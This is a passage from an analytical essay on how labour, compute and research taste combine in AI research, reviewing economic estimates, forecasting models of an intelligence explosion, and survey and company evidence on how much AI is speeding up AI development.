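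The same shortcut undermines the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Among years with the same training compute, only the number of staff can then change the compute-to-staff ratio. The regression therefore tests whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute. Companies did not, but that is little evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

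Later figures suggest that the one-third ratio may be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments. By that estimate, experiment compute was nine times final training compute, not a third of it. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a company can count trial runs as training. A constant ratio of nine would give the same elasticities as a constant ratio of a third, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant.

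Which of the two accounts is right depends on how small a useful experiment can be. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the main one, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. That fraction doesn't affect the estimated elasticity if it stays constant. But if researchers learn to use smaller fractions as the main run grows, so that a useful experiment needs the same compute each year, then total compute is the right input.

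A company could check this in its own records by finding, for each method it adopted over several years, the smallest run in which the benefit was clear. The second account is right if that size grew in proportion to the main training runs, and the first is right if it hardly grew.

### How much the data can support

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions, leaving out parts of the data or measuring them differently. The figures in brackets are the standard errors that allow for mistakes in the data.

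| Data used | Elasticity with total compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That description fits the right-hand column better than the left, where the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, making labour and compute mild complements. The practical difference from an elasticity of 1 would be small, because with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the starting pace. But this one change in how prices are measured moved the estimate by far more than its standard error.

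The deeper problem is that nearly everything changed at once. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became cheaper, pay rose, training runs grew enormously and investors put in far more money. A line fitted to such data mostly reflects the difference between the start and end of the period, which many explanations other than easy substitution would fit equally well. For example, a company with a windfall might be able to order chips immediately but absorb new researchers only slowly. It would then spend most of the money on chips even if it would have preferred a more even split, and the method would wrongly indicate easy substitution.

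Whitfill and Wu worried that if researchers became more productive, their pay and their use of compute might rise together without either causing the other. To reduce this problem, they used only the part of the change in relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, since those wages should not depend on what happens inside one AI company. The resulting elasticities were 2.77 and 0.13, close to the originals. However, local wages also rose over the decade, so this method does not remove the effect of a shared upward trend.

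The data include no measure of researcher quality or speed. How this omission affects the estimated elasticity depends on what better researchers improve. Suppose quality rose by about 2% for every 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute. If quality acts as extra labour, the estimate is biased towards 1, and a true value of 3 would appear as 2.6. If quality raises what each chip yields, the estimate is biased away from 1, and a true value of 2.3 would appear as 2.6. If quality multiplies the whole output, it does not change the best mix of staff and chips, so leaving it out does not bias the estimate.

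Better algorithms also let each chip do more. If they improved at the same rate as the relative price of compute fell, the true elasticity of substitution would be about 1.8, rather than the estimated 2.58.

Even perfect spending data would mainly show how well more researchers can substitute for compute, because companies have never been able to hire a much faster or better workforce.

### How later models treat experiment compute

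Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings "inconclusive". They work out how much improvements in AI must increase research effort for progress to accelerate without more chips or human staff, rather than picking an elasticity. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. By their estimates, a one-point rise requires roughly a 15% improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and 15% more research effort produces that improvement. The process therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

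Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of AI progress raises labour productivity by 9%. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold productivity gain from AI, reported by Anthropic staff, over 16 points of progress, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Research also depends on compute, so if labour has a third of the weight, a 9% gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 3%. The benefit of each further point then shrinks as experiments become scarce, and it shrinks faster if the elasticity of substitution is low, meaning that labour and experiments strongly complement each other.

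In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough for progress to accelerate on its own. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks.

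Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and progress accelerated on its own in 49% of them. Uncertainty about the elasticity explained only 2% of the variation in that outcome, while uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress explained 45%. The elasticity mattered little because it affects only the condition on capability, which the central estimates satisfy easily. That condition requires each doubling of research effort to double, at least once, the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Each doubling of effort doubles that limit about 3.5 times at the central elasticity of 0.61, and about 1.35 times even at an elasticity of zero.

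This is no reason to dismiss compute bottlenecks. Tadepalli's elasticity is between different research tasks, and compute in the model only runs AI workers. As the paper states, the model leaves out experiment compute, which may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Adding experiments could change the result, because efficiency doubles only 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, just above the 1 that acceleration requires. If experiments had two thirds of the weight and an elasticity of 1 with labour, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, that figure would fall to about a third of its value, far below 1. The model also counts an AI with superhuman research taste only as a more efficient worker.

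### Experiments that vary labour and compute

A company could avoid most of these problems by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill suggested randomising compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials. The most informative design would vary both inputs, because the elasticity determines how the value of extra labour changes with the amount of compute. The table shows how many times faster research would go with ten times the labour, assuming equal weights.

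| Elasticity | With a tenth of the compute | With the usual compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Staff and chips are complements if extra staff help most where chips are plentiful, and substitutes if extra staff help most where chips are scarce.

Such a trial would be expensive with human staff, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. Companies could then also test much larger changes, since they can run a hundred times as many agents but can't hire a hundred times as many researchers for a test. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. But doubling the researchers has almost the same effect at an elasticity of 0.71 as at 1, and no manager could judge so small a difference.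 The effects would differ more for a hundredfold change, but managers would have less experience to draw on.

Companies could also publish more of the data that Whitfill and Wu had to guess. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report what share of their research and development spending goes to compute, and calls this highly feasible because they already track such spending for budgeting and taxes.

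A breakdown of how companies use their research compute would be even more useful now that AI does part of the labour. The same chips can run AI researchers or experiments, so a company chooses between the two every time it allocates them. OpenAI said, in a statement cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. This would suggest substitution if the tools had only become cheaper, but they also became more capable.

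*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared researchers of different quality under the same compute budget. It set eight AI research problems for 24 human experts and 20 AI models, giving each participant up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. For each problem, the study compared how much compute each model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score.

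The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as those experts. With identical coding help, better judgement therefore made the strongest model about 85 times as efficient with compute as the weakest.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking helps by making one model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. By comparison, Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5 on four of the problems. In this setting, switching to a better researcher saved much more compute than making the same researcher think longer.

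Better models also made more use of the compute they had. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of runs by the newer model Fable 5.1 still improved their result, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5. This fits the idea that researcher quality raises the value of compute. An economic model that treats quality only as extra labour would understate this effect when labour is already plentiful.

These results come from problems that suit small experiments, each with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn retested two models and withheld the scoring method, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The participants also ran one experiment at a time, so a model twice as efficient finished in half the time on the same chip, but could not necessarily have done the same work with half as many chips.

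*TasteVal* kept the compute budget the same for everyone, so its results cannot fill in the table above. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which experimenters can change an AI research agent's budget while holding everything else fixed. The agent decides how much of that budget to use for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Varying the number or ability of the agents at each budget would show how labour and compute combine.

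METR (2026) compares human and AI labour in the nanoGPT speedrun. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposes finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. To measure substitution between labour and compute, experimenters would also need to record spending on chips for experiments separately from spending on human or AI labour. Even then, runs on one chip or a few could not show whether the same savings hold near the frontier, where only the largest companies have enough compute to run the test.

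## How forecasts turn researcher quality into a pace of progress

Forecasters need an estimate of the effect of better researchers on the pace of progress. No company has run the large experiment that would measure it, so forecasters have used the small surveys of researchers instead. Their results differ widely, partly because they include researcher quality at different points in their models.

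### Three routes to a 25-fold speed-up

The "superhuman AI researcher" of the AI 2027 scenario matches a company's best researcher, but works thirty times as fast and has thirty copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that it would give a progress multiplier of 25 with no extra compute. They had estimated the multiplier in three ways:

| Method | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
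| Multiplying the gains from each way to save compute | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Changing an imagined company step by step | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Scaling up the answers of Forethought's five interviewees | 24 | 5 to 112 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected 417 because it "feels too high". The savings overlap, but modest errors in the estimates would also be enough to explain the gap. The 417 is the product of twelve factors, five for an AI that only codes and seven more for one that does all research work. If each factor were 26% too high, the correct product would be about 25. Multiplying separate gains also gave a higher figure for the five interviewees. Their overall estimates averaged about 5, but when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the gains that each expected from separate improvements, the average was 14.

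The step-by-step estimate starts with a company's present staff and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Factor | Running total | Source of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 | Poll of six researchers, adjusted |
| Thirty copies of each person | 3 | 21 | Guess |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | 53 | Survey of eight researchers, adjusted |
| The copies share blind spots | about 0.5 | 27 | Guess |

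The running total ends at 27 instead of 26 because the table uses the middle of each range, while Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated over the full ranges. They chose the factor of 3 for extra copies by listing what the copies could do while compute was short, such as stopping runs early or working on theory.

Researcher quality contributes little here. The loss of diversity roughly halves the 2.5-fold gain, so replacing the original staff with copies of the best researcher adds only about 30%. The remaining 21-fold gain comes from the researchers' greater speed and number.

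The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, so an error in that survey figure would move them together. They also differ on the effect of researchers' speed and numbers. In the step-by-step estimate, 900 times the labour makes algorithmic progress 21 times as fast, while the interviewees' answers imply about 10 times. The totals match only because the interview estimate leaves out the loss of diversity. Forethought had asked about thirty copies of every employee, a workforce as varied as the original, so copies of a single system should do somewhat worse. Applying the step-by-step estimate's diversity factor of about 0.5 would lower 24 to about 12.

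### From 25 to 2,000

For AI better than any human researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate on taste. Their next milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", is ahead of the best person at a company by twice the gap between that person and the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. They took that gap to be a factor of 3.25, the survey's figure for taste, rather than 6.25, its figure for all skills, because engineering would probably no longer hold such a system back. Applying the factor of 3.25 twice gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. They then multiplied by another 8 for an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, which gives 2,000.

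Small changes in the survey answer matter much more here. If the gap in taste were 2 instead of 3.25, the superintelligent researcher would have a multiplier of 100. If it were 5, the multiplier would be 625.

To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to make the same progress without AI. They assumed that the field would have done about ten years of research, at its 2025 pace, by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, and that matching the best researcher would take five more years, or 50% more research. Two more gaps of that size would each multiply the total by 1.5, raising it from 15 years to about 34, so people would need another 19 years. If the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 by a steady percentage with each year of research completed, those 19 years of research take about 0.3 years.

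The 19-year figure is very uncertain, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years. With the same multipliers, 380 years of human research would take about six years.

### Taste outside the compute ceiling

In December 2025 the same group published a new model, which simulates the research process instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the constant-elasticity formula for only part of that process:

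X = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Research effort = T × X

Here X is experiment throughput, the rate at which a company completes experiments. K is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. The adjustment for coding labour is roughly a square root, so a hundred times as many coders count as about ten times the labour. T is the average research taste of the company's researchers, human and AI.

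The modellers' median for ρ is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements, so a fixed amount of compute limits throughput however much labour is added. They are very unsure how high that limit is. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

Taste is outside the brackets, so this ceiling does not apply to it. The model therefore assumes an answer to the main question in dispute. Kokotajlo and Lifland had defended this assumption in their earlier forecast, arguing that if an AI chose experiments that were ten times as valuable, progress would be ten times as fast however slow the rest of the work was. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if such experiments exist, the company has the resources to run them, and the AI can recognise them before running them.

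The model also makes an AI's taste depend on the effective compute used to train it, not on how many research results it has learned from. In the model, a shortage of experiments can slow the growth of taste only indirectly, by slowing the improvement of algorithms. If researchers acquire judgement mainly by watching experiments, taste would depend more closely on the number of experiments than the model assumes.

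The model's 3.4-fold gain from raising everyone to the level of the best comes from its assumption that the logarithm of human taste follows a bell curve. The best researcher in a thousand, with 3.7 times the median taste, is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. One standard deviation therefore adds ln(3.7)/3.1, or 0.42, to the logarithm of taste. The average taste is then e^(0.42²/2), or about 1.09, times the median, so the best researcher has 3.7/1.09, or 3.4, times the average taste. With 3.4 in place of AI 2027's 2.5, the step-by-step estimate would rise from 26 to about 35.

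In the model, AI replaces each person whose taste is worse than its own. The table shows how much this improves the company's average taste.

| AI's taste matches | AI's taste (median = 1) | Company's taste, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher | 1 | 1.12 times |
| The 90th-percentile researcher | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| The best in a thousand | 3.7 | 3.4 times |

An AI as good as the median researcher improves the company's taste by only 12%, because it replaces the weaker half of the staff, whose taste was not much worse. Most of the benefit comes as the AI improves from good to excellent. If this is right, a company could use AI with respectable judgement for some time without progressing much faster.

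### Extending the curve beyond the best human

By the same rule, if three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. This is roughly the level of AI 2027's superintelligent researcher. One commenter on the model had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good.

Nobody could know this from observing people. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median. The extrapolation also magnifies any error in the human data, as this table shows:

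| Best compared with median (3 standard deviations) | At 6 standard deviations | At 9 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 244 |

If one person thinks the best researchers have twice the median taste and another thinks they have 6.25 times as much, their estimates for people differ by a factor of three, but their estimates for the AI differ by a factor of thirty.

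The case for large gains above the human range starts from the observation that gains show no sign of levelling off within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it would be a coincidence if the best researcher alive were also close to the best possible. They compare this to guessing that something that has lasted many years will probably last many more. By analogy, the limit of human research skill might be as far above today's best people as they are above their ordinary colleagues, though Kokotajlo and Lifland call this "highly speculative". They also suggest that with a thousand or a million Earths to choose from, we might find someone with ten times the taste of today's best.

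Their own later distribution gives a smaller figure. If each Earth has 10,000 AI researchers, a million Earths have ten billion. The best of these would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the median, compared with 3.7 for the best researcher on one Earth, and would have only about three times as much taste as that researcher. A tenfold advantage would need a distribution with a heavier tail.

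AI need not have the limitations of a human brain, however. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate how far AI software could improve after AI takes over AI research. They assume that training such an AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning is also far from ideal, because people live too briefly to absorb much data and brain cells signal slowly. Counting both the gap with humans and the room for improvement beyond them, they estimate that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. The upper part of that range involves a lot of guesswork. The range also describes software as a whole, and an AI could learn very efficiently and still be unable to predict the result of a noisy experiment.

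The main reason to expect limits on taste is that better judgement cannot make a poor set of available experiments valuable, or reveal what nobody could foresee. The modellers accept that taste has a limit, and their model slows its growth as it gets closer. They consider steady multiplication a good approximation only around the human range. The survey of twelve people supports the approximation in that range, because it showed almost no levelling off between the 90th percentile and the top, but it cannot show where the limit is.

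### When better taste produces still better taste

An AI with better taste improves algorithms faster, and better algorithms allow the company to train an AI with better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on a race between the growth of taste and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency S changes at this rate:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose that training compute and experiment throughput stay fixed, and that AI taste doubles m times whenever S doubles. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, progress gets faster and faster through improvements in taste alone, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

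Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m−1) times as long as the one before. At the median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Better taste then still speeds up research, but it cannot sustain the acceleration by itself. In 38% of the model's simulations, m is high enough for the doublings to get shorter. AI 2027 had implied that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before.

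The modellers trace most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. They based the new estimate on how fast AI systems had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures. Research taste could improve more slowly than those skills, because researchers often wait a long time to learn whether a choice was good.

Modest changes in the inputs can reverse the result. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, gave new estimates. Lifland had raised his after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste. The next table applies the August estimates to the condition above, keeping β and all other values from December. The speed of improvement is in standard deviations of human taste per year of AI progress at its 2025 pace.

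| Estimates | Speed of improvement | Best compared with median | m | Time for each doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

All three forecasters use similar figures for the gap between the best researchers and the median. They differ mainly on how quickly AI taste improves, and that difference is enough to put them on opposite sides of the line. Even a large survey about human colleagues could not settle this disagreement.

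The August version also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely. However good an AI's taste is, the company still has to train its successor, and with fixed compute it can shorten that training run only by using less computation or using it more efficiently.

Some parts of taste may also improve faster than others. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a later version of the model and separates two kinds of judgement. One is knowing whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full size, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects real value, which is much harder to check.

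If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations a year, AI matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task in June 2027. If judgement of real value improves by only 0.5 a year, the date moves to February 2029. The 0.5 figure is an assumption, but the 20-month delay shows how much a forecast can depend on treating taste as a single skill.

### Counting better researchers as more researchers

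Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in quality into extra workers. Their model gives labour and compute an elasticity of substitution of 1, so limited compute puts no ceiling on the pace of research. They start with the workforce from Forethought's interviews, which has thirty equally able copies of each researcher, all thinking thirty times as fast. With labour and compute weighted equally, the extra speed multiplies the pace of research by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The extra copies multiply it by only 2.8 because of the parallelisation penalty, so research becomes about 15 times as fast overall.

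Forethought compares this with estimates from surveys and from AI 2027, most of which are 10 or higher, and settles on a median of 8 with a range from 2 to 32. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as an improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI, so a cleverer AI counts as a larger number of ordinary ones. They then estimate r, the number of times software doubles when total research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

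They start with 1.4, from a study of how efficiently image-recognition systems learn. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, raise it again for improvements made after the main training run, and then lower it because compute is fixed and improvements become harder to find, which gives 1.2. Without the doubling for capability, the same adjustments would give about 0.6, and progress would slow after its initial jump. The forecast of an accelerating explosion therefore depends on how many extra researchers a gain in quality is assumed to equal.

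This conversion can seem absurd for very able researchers, since no crowd of average physicists would have done Einstein's work. When a reader raised this objection, Davidson replied that he needed the comparison to hold only for small differences. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same speedup as tripling the number of average researchers. If each further standard deviation multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, someone 5.7 standard deviations above average makes progress ten times as fast. In the model, this person counts as about 500 extra workers. In reality, 500 average workers might achieve much less than this person, but the model also assumes that extra workers never stop being useful. Davidson hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

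Extra workers can replace a much faster researcher only because the model has no compute ceiling. If compute limited the speedup to 5.7 times, the sceptics' ceiling, no number of extra workers could replace someone who made research ten times as fast.

Davidson also compared his exchange rate with the survey of eight researchers. His median assumptions imply that ten times the effective training compute produces AI that does research 4 times as fast. He then combined the survey with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. At first he used the 2.5-fold gain from upgrading a real company, which gave a speedup of only 1.5 times for the same tenfold increase. A reader pointed out that the right comparison was the 6.25-fold gap between an all-best and an all-median company, which raised the estimate to 2.2 times.

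That is still well below 4, and the difference compounds. After a thousandfold increase in effective compute, research would be 64 times as fast under Davidson's assumption, but 11 times as fast under the survey-based figure. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to quality.

The lower figure would also change Davidson's forecast. With his parallelisation penalty, a 2.2-fold gain in quality from ten times the effective compute makes each doubling of effective compute worth about 1.1 doublings of the workforce, rather than the 2 he assumed. His median r would then fall from 1.2 to about 0.7, and progress would no longer accelerate. But Greenblatt assumed that a company would use part of any improvement to run more copies and make them think faster. If the company put all of it into ability, quality would rise more than 2.2-fold. The survey is also too small to outweigh the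 other evidence behind Davidson's estimate, which includes studies of human productivity.

Even without that correction, Davidson and Houlden expect slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did in AI 2027. They give about a 60% chance that AI software would bring more than three years of normal AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. They also roughly estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median AI 2027 forecast.

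### A model that leaves taste out

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and many of them are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, uses eight:

dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^a × C^z × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents a and z determine how much labour and compute matter. When AI takes over a task, people spend their time on the rest. If AI can do 99% of tasks, people concentrate on the last 1%, and their labour counts a hundred times as much.

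Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight, so a is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With fixed compute and staff, automating 99% of research tasks would make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as with no automation. In most of the model's simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, because compute and staff keep growing and automation continues beyond 99%.

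Kwa uses an elasticity of 1, as Davidson and Houlden do. He argues that the choice matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour makes research 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, and 6.7 times as fast with the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155. The difference is noticeable but much smaller than the uncertainty about taste.

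In Kwa's model, an AI that does a task brilliantly contributes no more than one that does it adequately, because the remaining human work always limits the speed of research. METR therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and says that progress after that could be faster if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient. If we multiply the model's result for 99% automation by the 3.4-fold gain from matching the best human taste, research becomes 5 to 17 times as fast. But part of that gain may already be in the model, because Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires.

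## What has happened as AI takes over research work

AI has already taken over most of the coding, which is a large part of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This partly tests what faster workers can do, because coding became much faster while people still chose most of the research directions and experiments still took time to run.

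### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated how much this increase might speed up research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding.

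Coding was only half the job, so if code and the rest of the work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa then accounts for compute using Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. Most of the eightfold gain is therefore lost before compute is taken into account.

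The 2.8 barely changes if the elasticity is different:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding and more of it thinking. AI must then have made coding very fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If the elasticity were zero, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else. Kwa therefore rules out a strict bottleneck between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, but his calculation does not test for a bottleneck between researchers and compute.

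It also assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same function now takes 1.83 times as many lines, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, then in Kwa's model researchers produce about 1.8 to 2.1 times as much, and research goes only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central guess is that researchers produce 2.5 times as much, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

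Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck. Anthropic's staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### What researchers report about speed and value

In late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies told Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI was making their companies' algorithmic progress about 1.15 times as fast. That figure predates the wide use of coding agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents to recent surveys report higher figures, but mostly for their own work, which AI can speed up much more than it speeds up a company's progress.

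Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Its questions about value included how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as what they had delivered the previous month, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

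Gains in speed and gains in value can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but gains little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median gain in speed was 3 times, while the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, the median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

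In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.4 to 2 times gain in value makes research only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast if compute stays fixed. Using the speed figure of 3 instead would give an estimate of 1.8 times.

The respondents may not have thought hard about their numbers. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies than to the one about months, because several people have to coordinate their work, but the answers showed no clear difference. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

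Controlled trials would be more reliable, but AI has become so useful that they are hard to run. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers in its trial withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR (2026) tried using records of coding sessions instead, and estimated that the tasks seven of its technical staff gave to AI would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher who made the estimate thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

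In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with the company's Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was 4 times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, cited in an Anthropic risk report, provided little evidence because its sample was small and because of how it framed its questions.

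### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Outsiders have since studied a company's results as well as its staff's opinions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models.

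METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores also come largely from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

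Anthropic's statements have been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. The acceleration still exceeded some informed expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

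The index measures how capable models are, so it reflects both algorithmic progress and growth in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If training compute accounted for half of progress before the acceleration and its contribution continues at the same pace, algorithmic progress must be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

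Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers. She thinks algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, that requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

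Cotra compares this gain to letting every researcher do ten days of work each calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, no matter how many.

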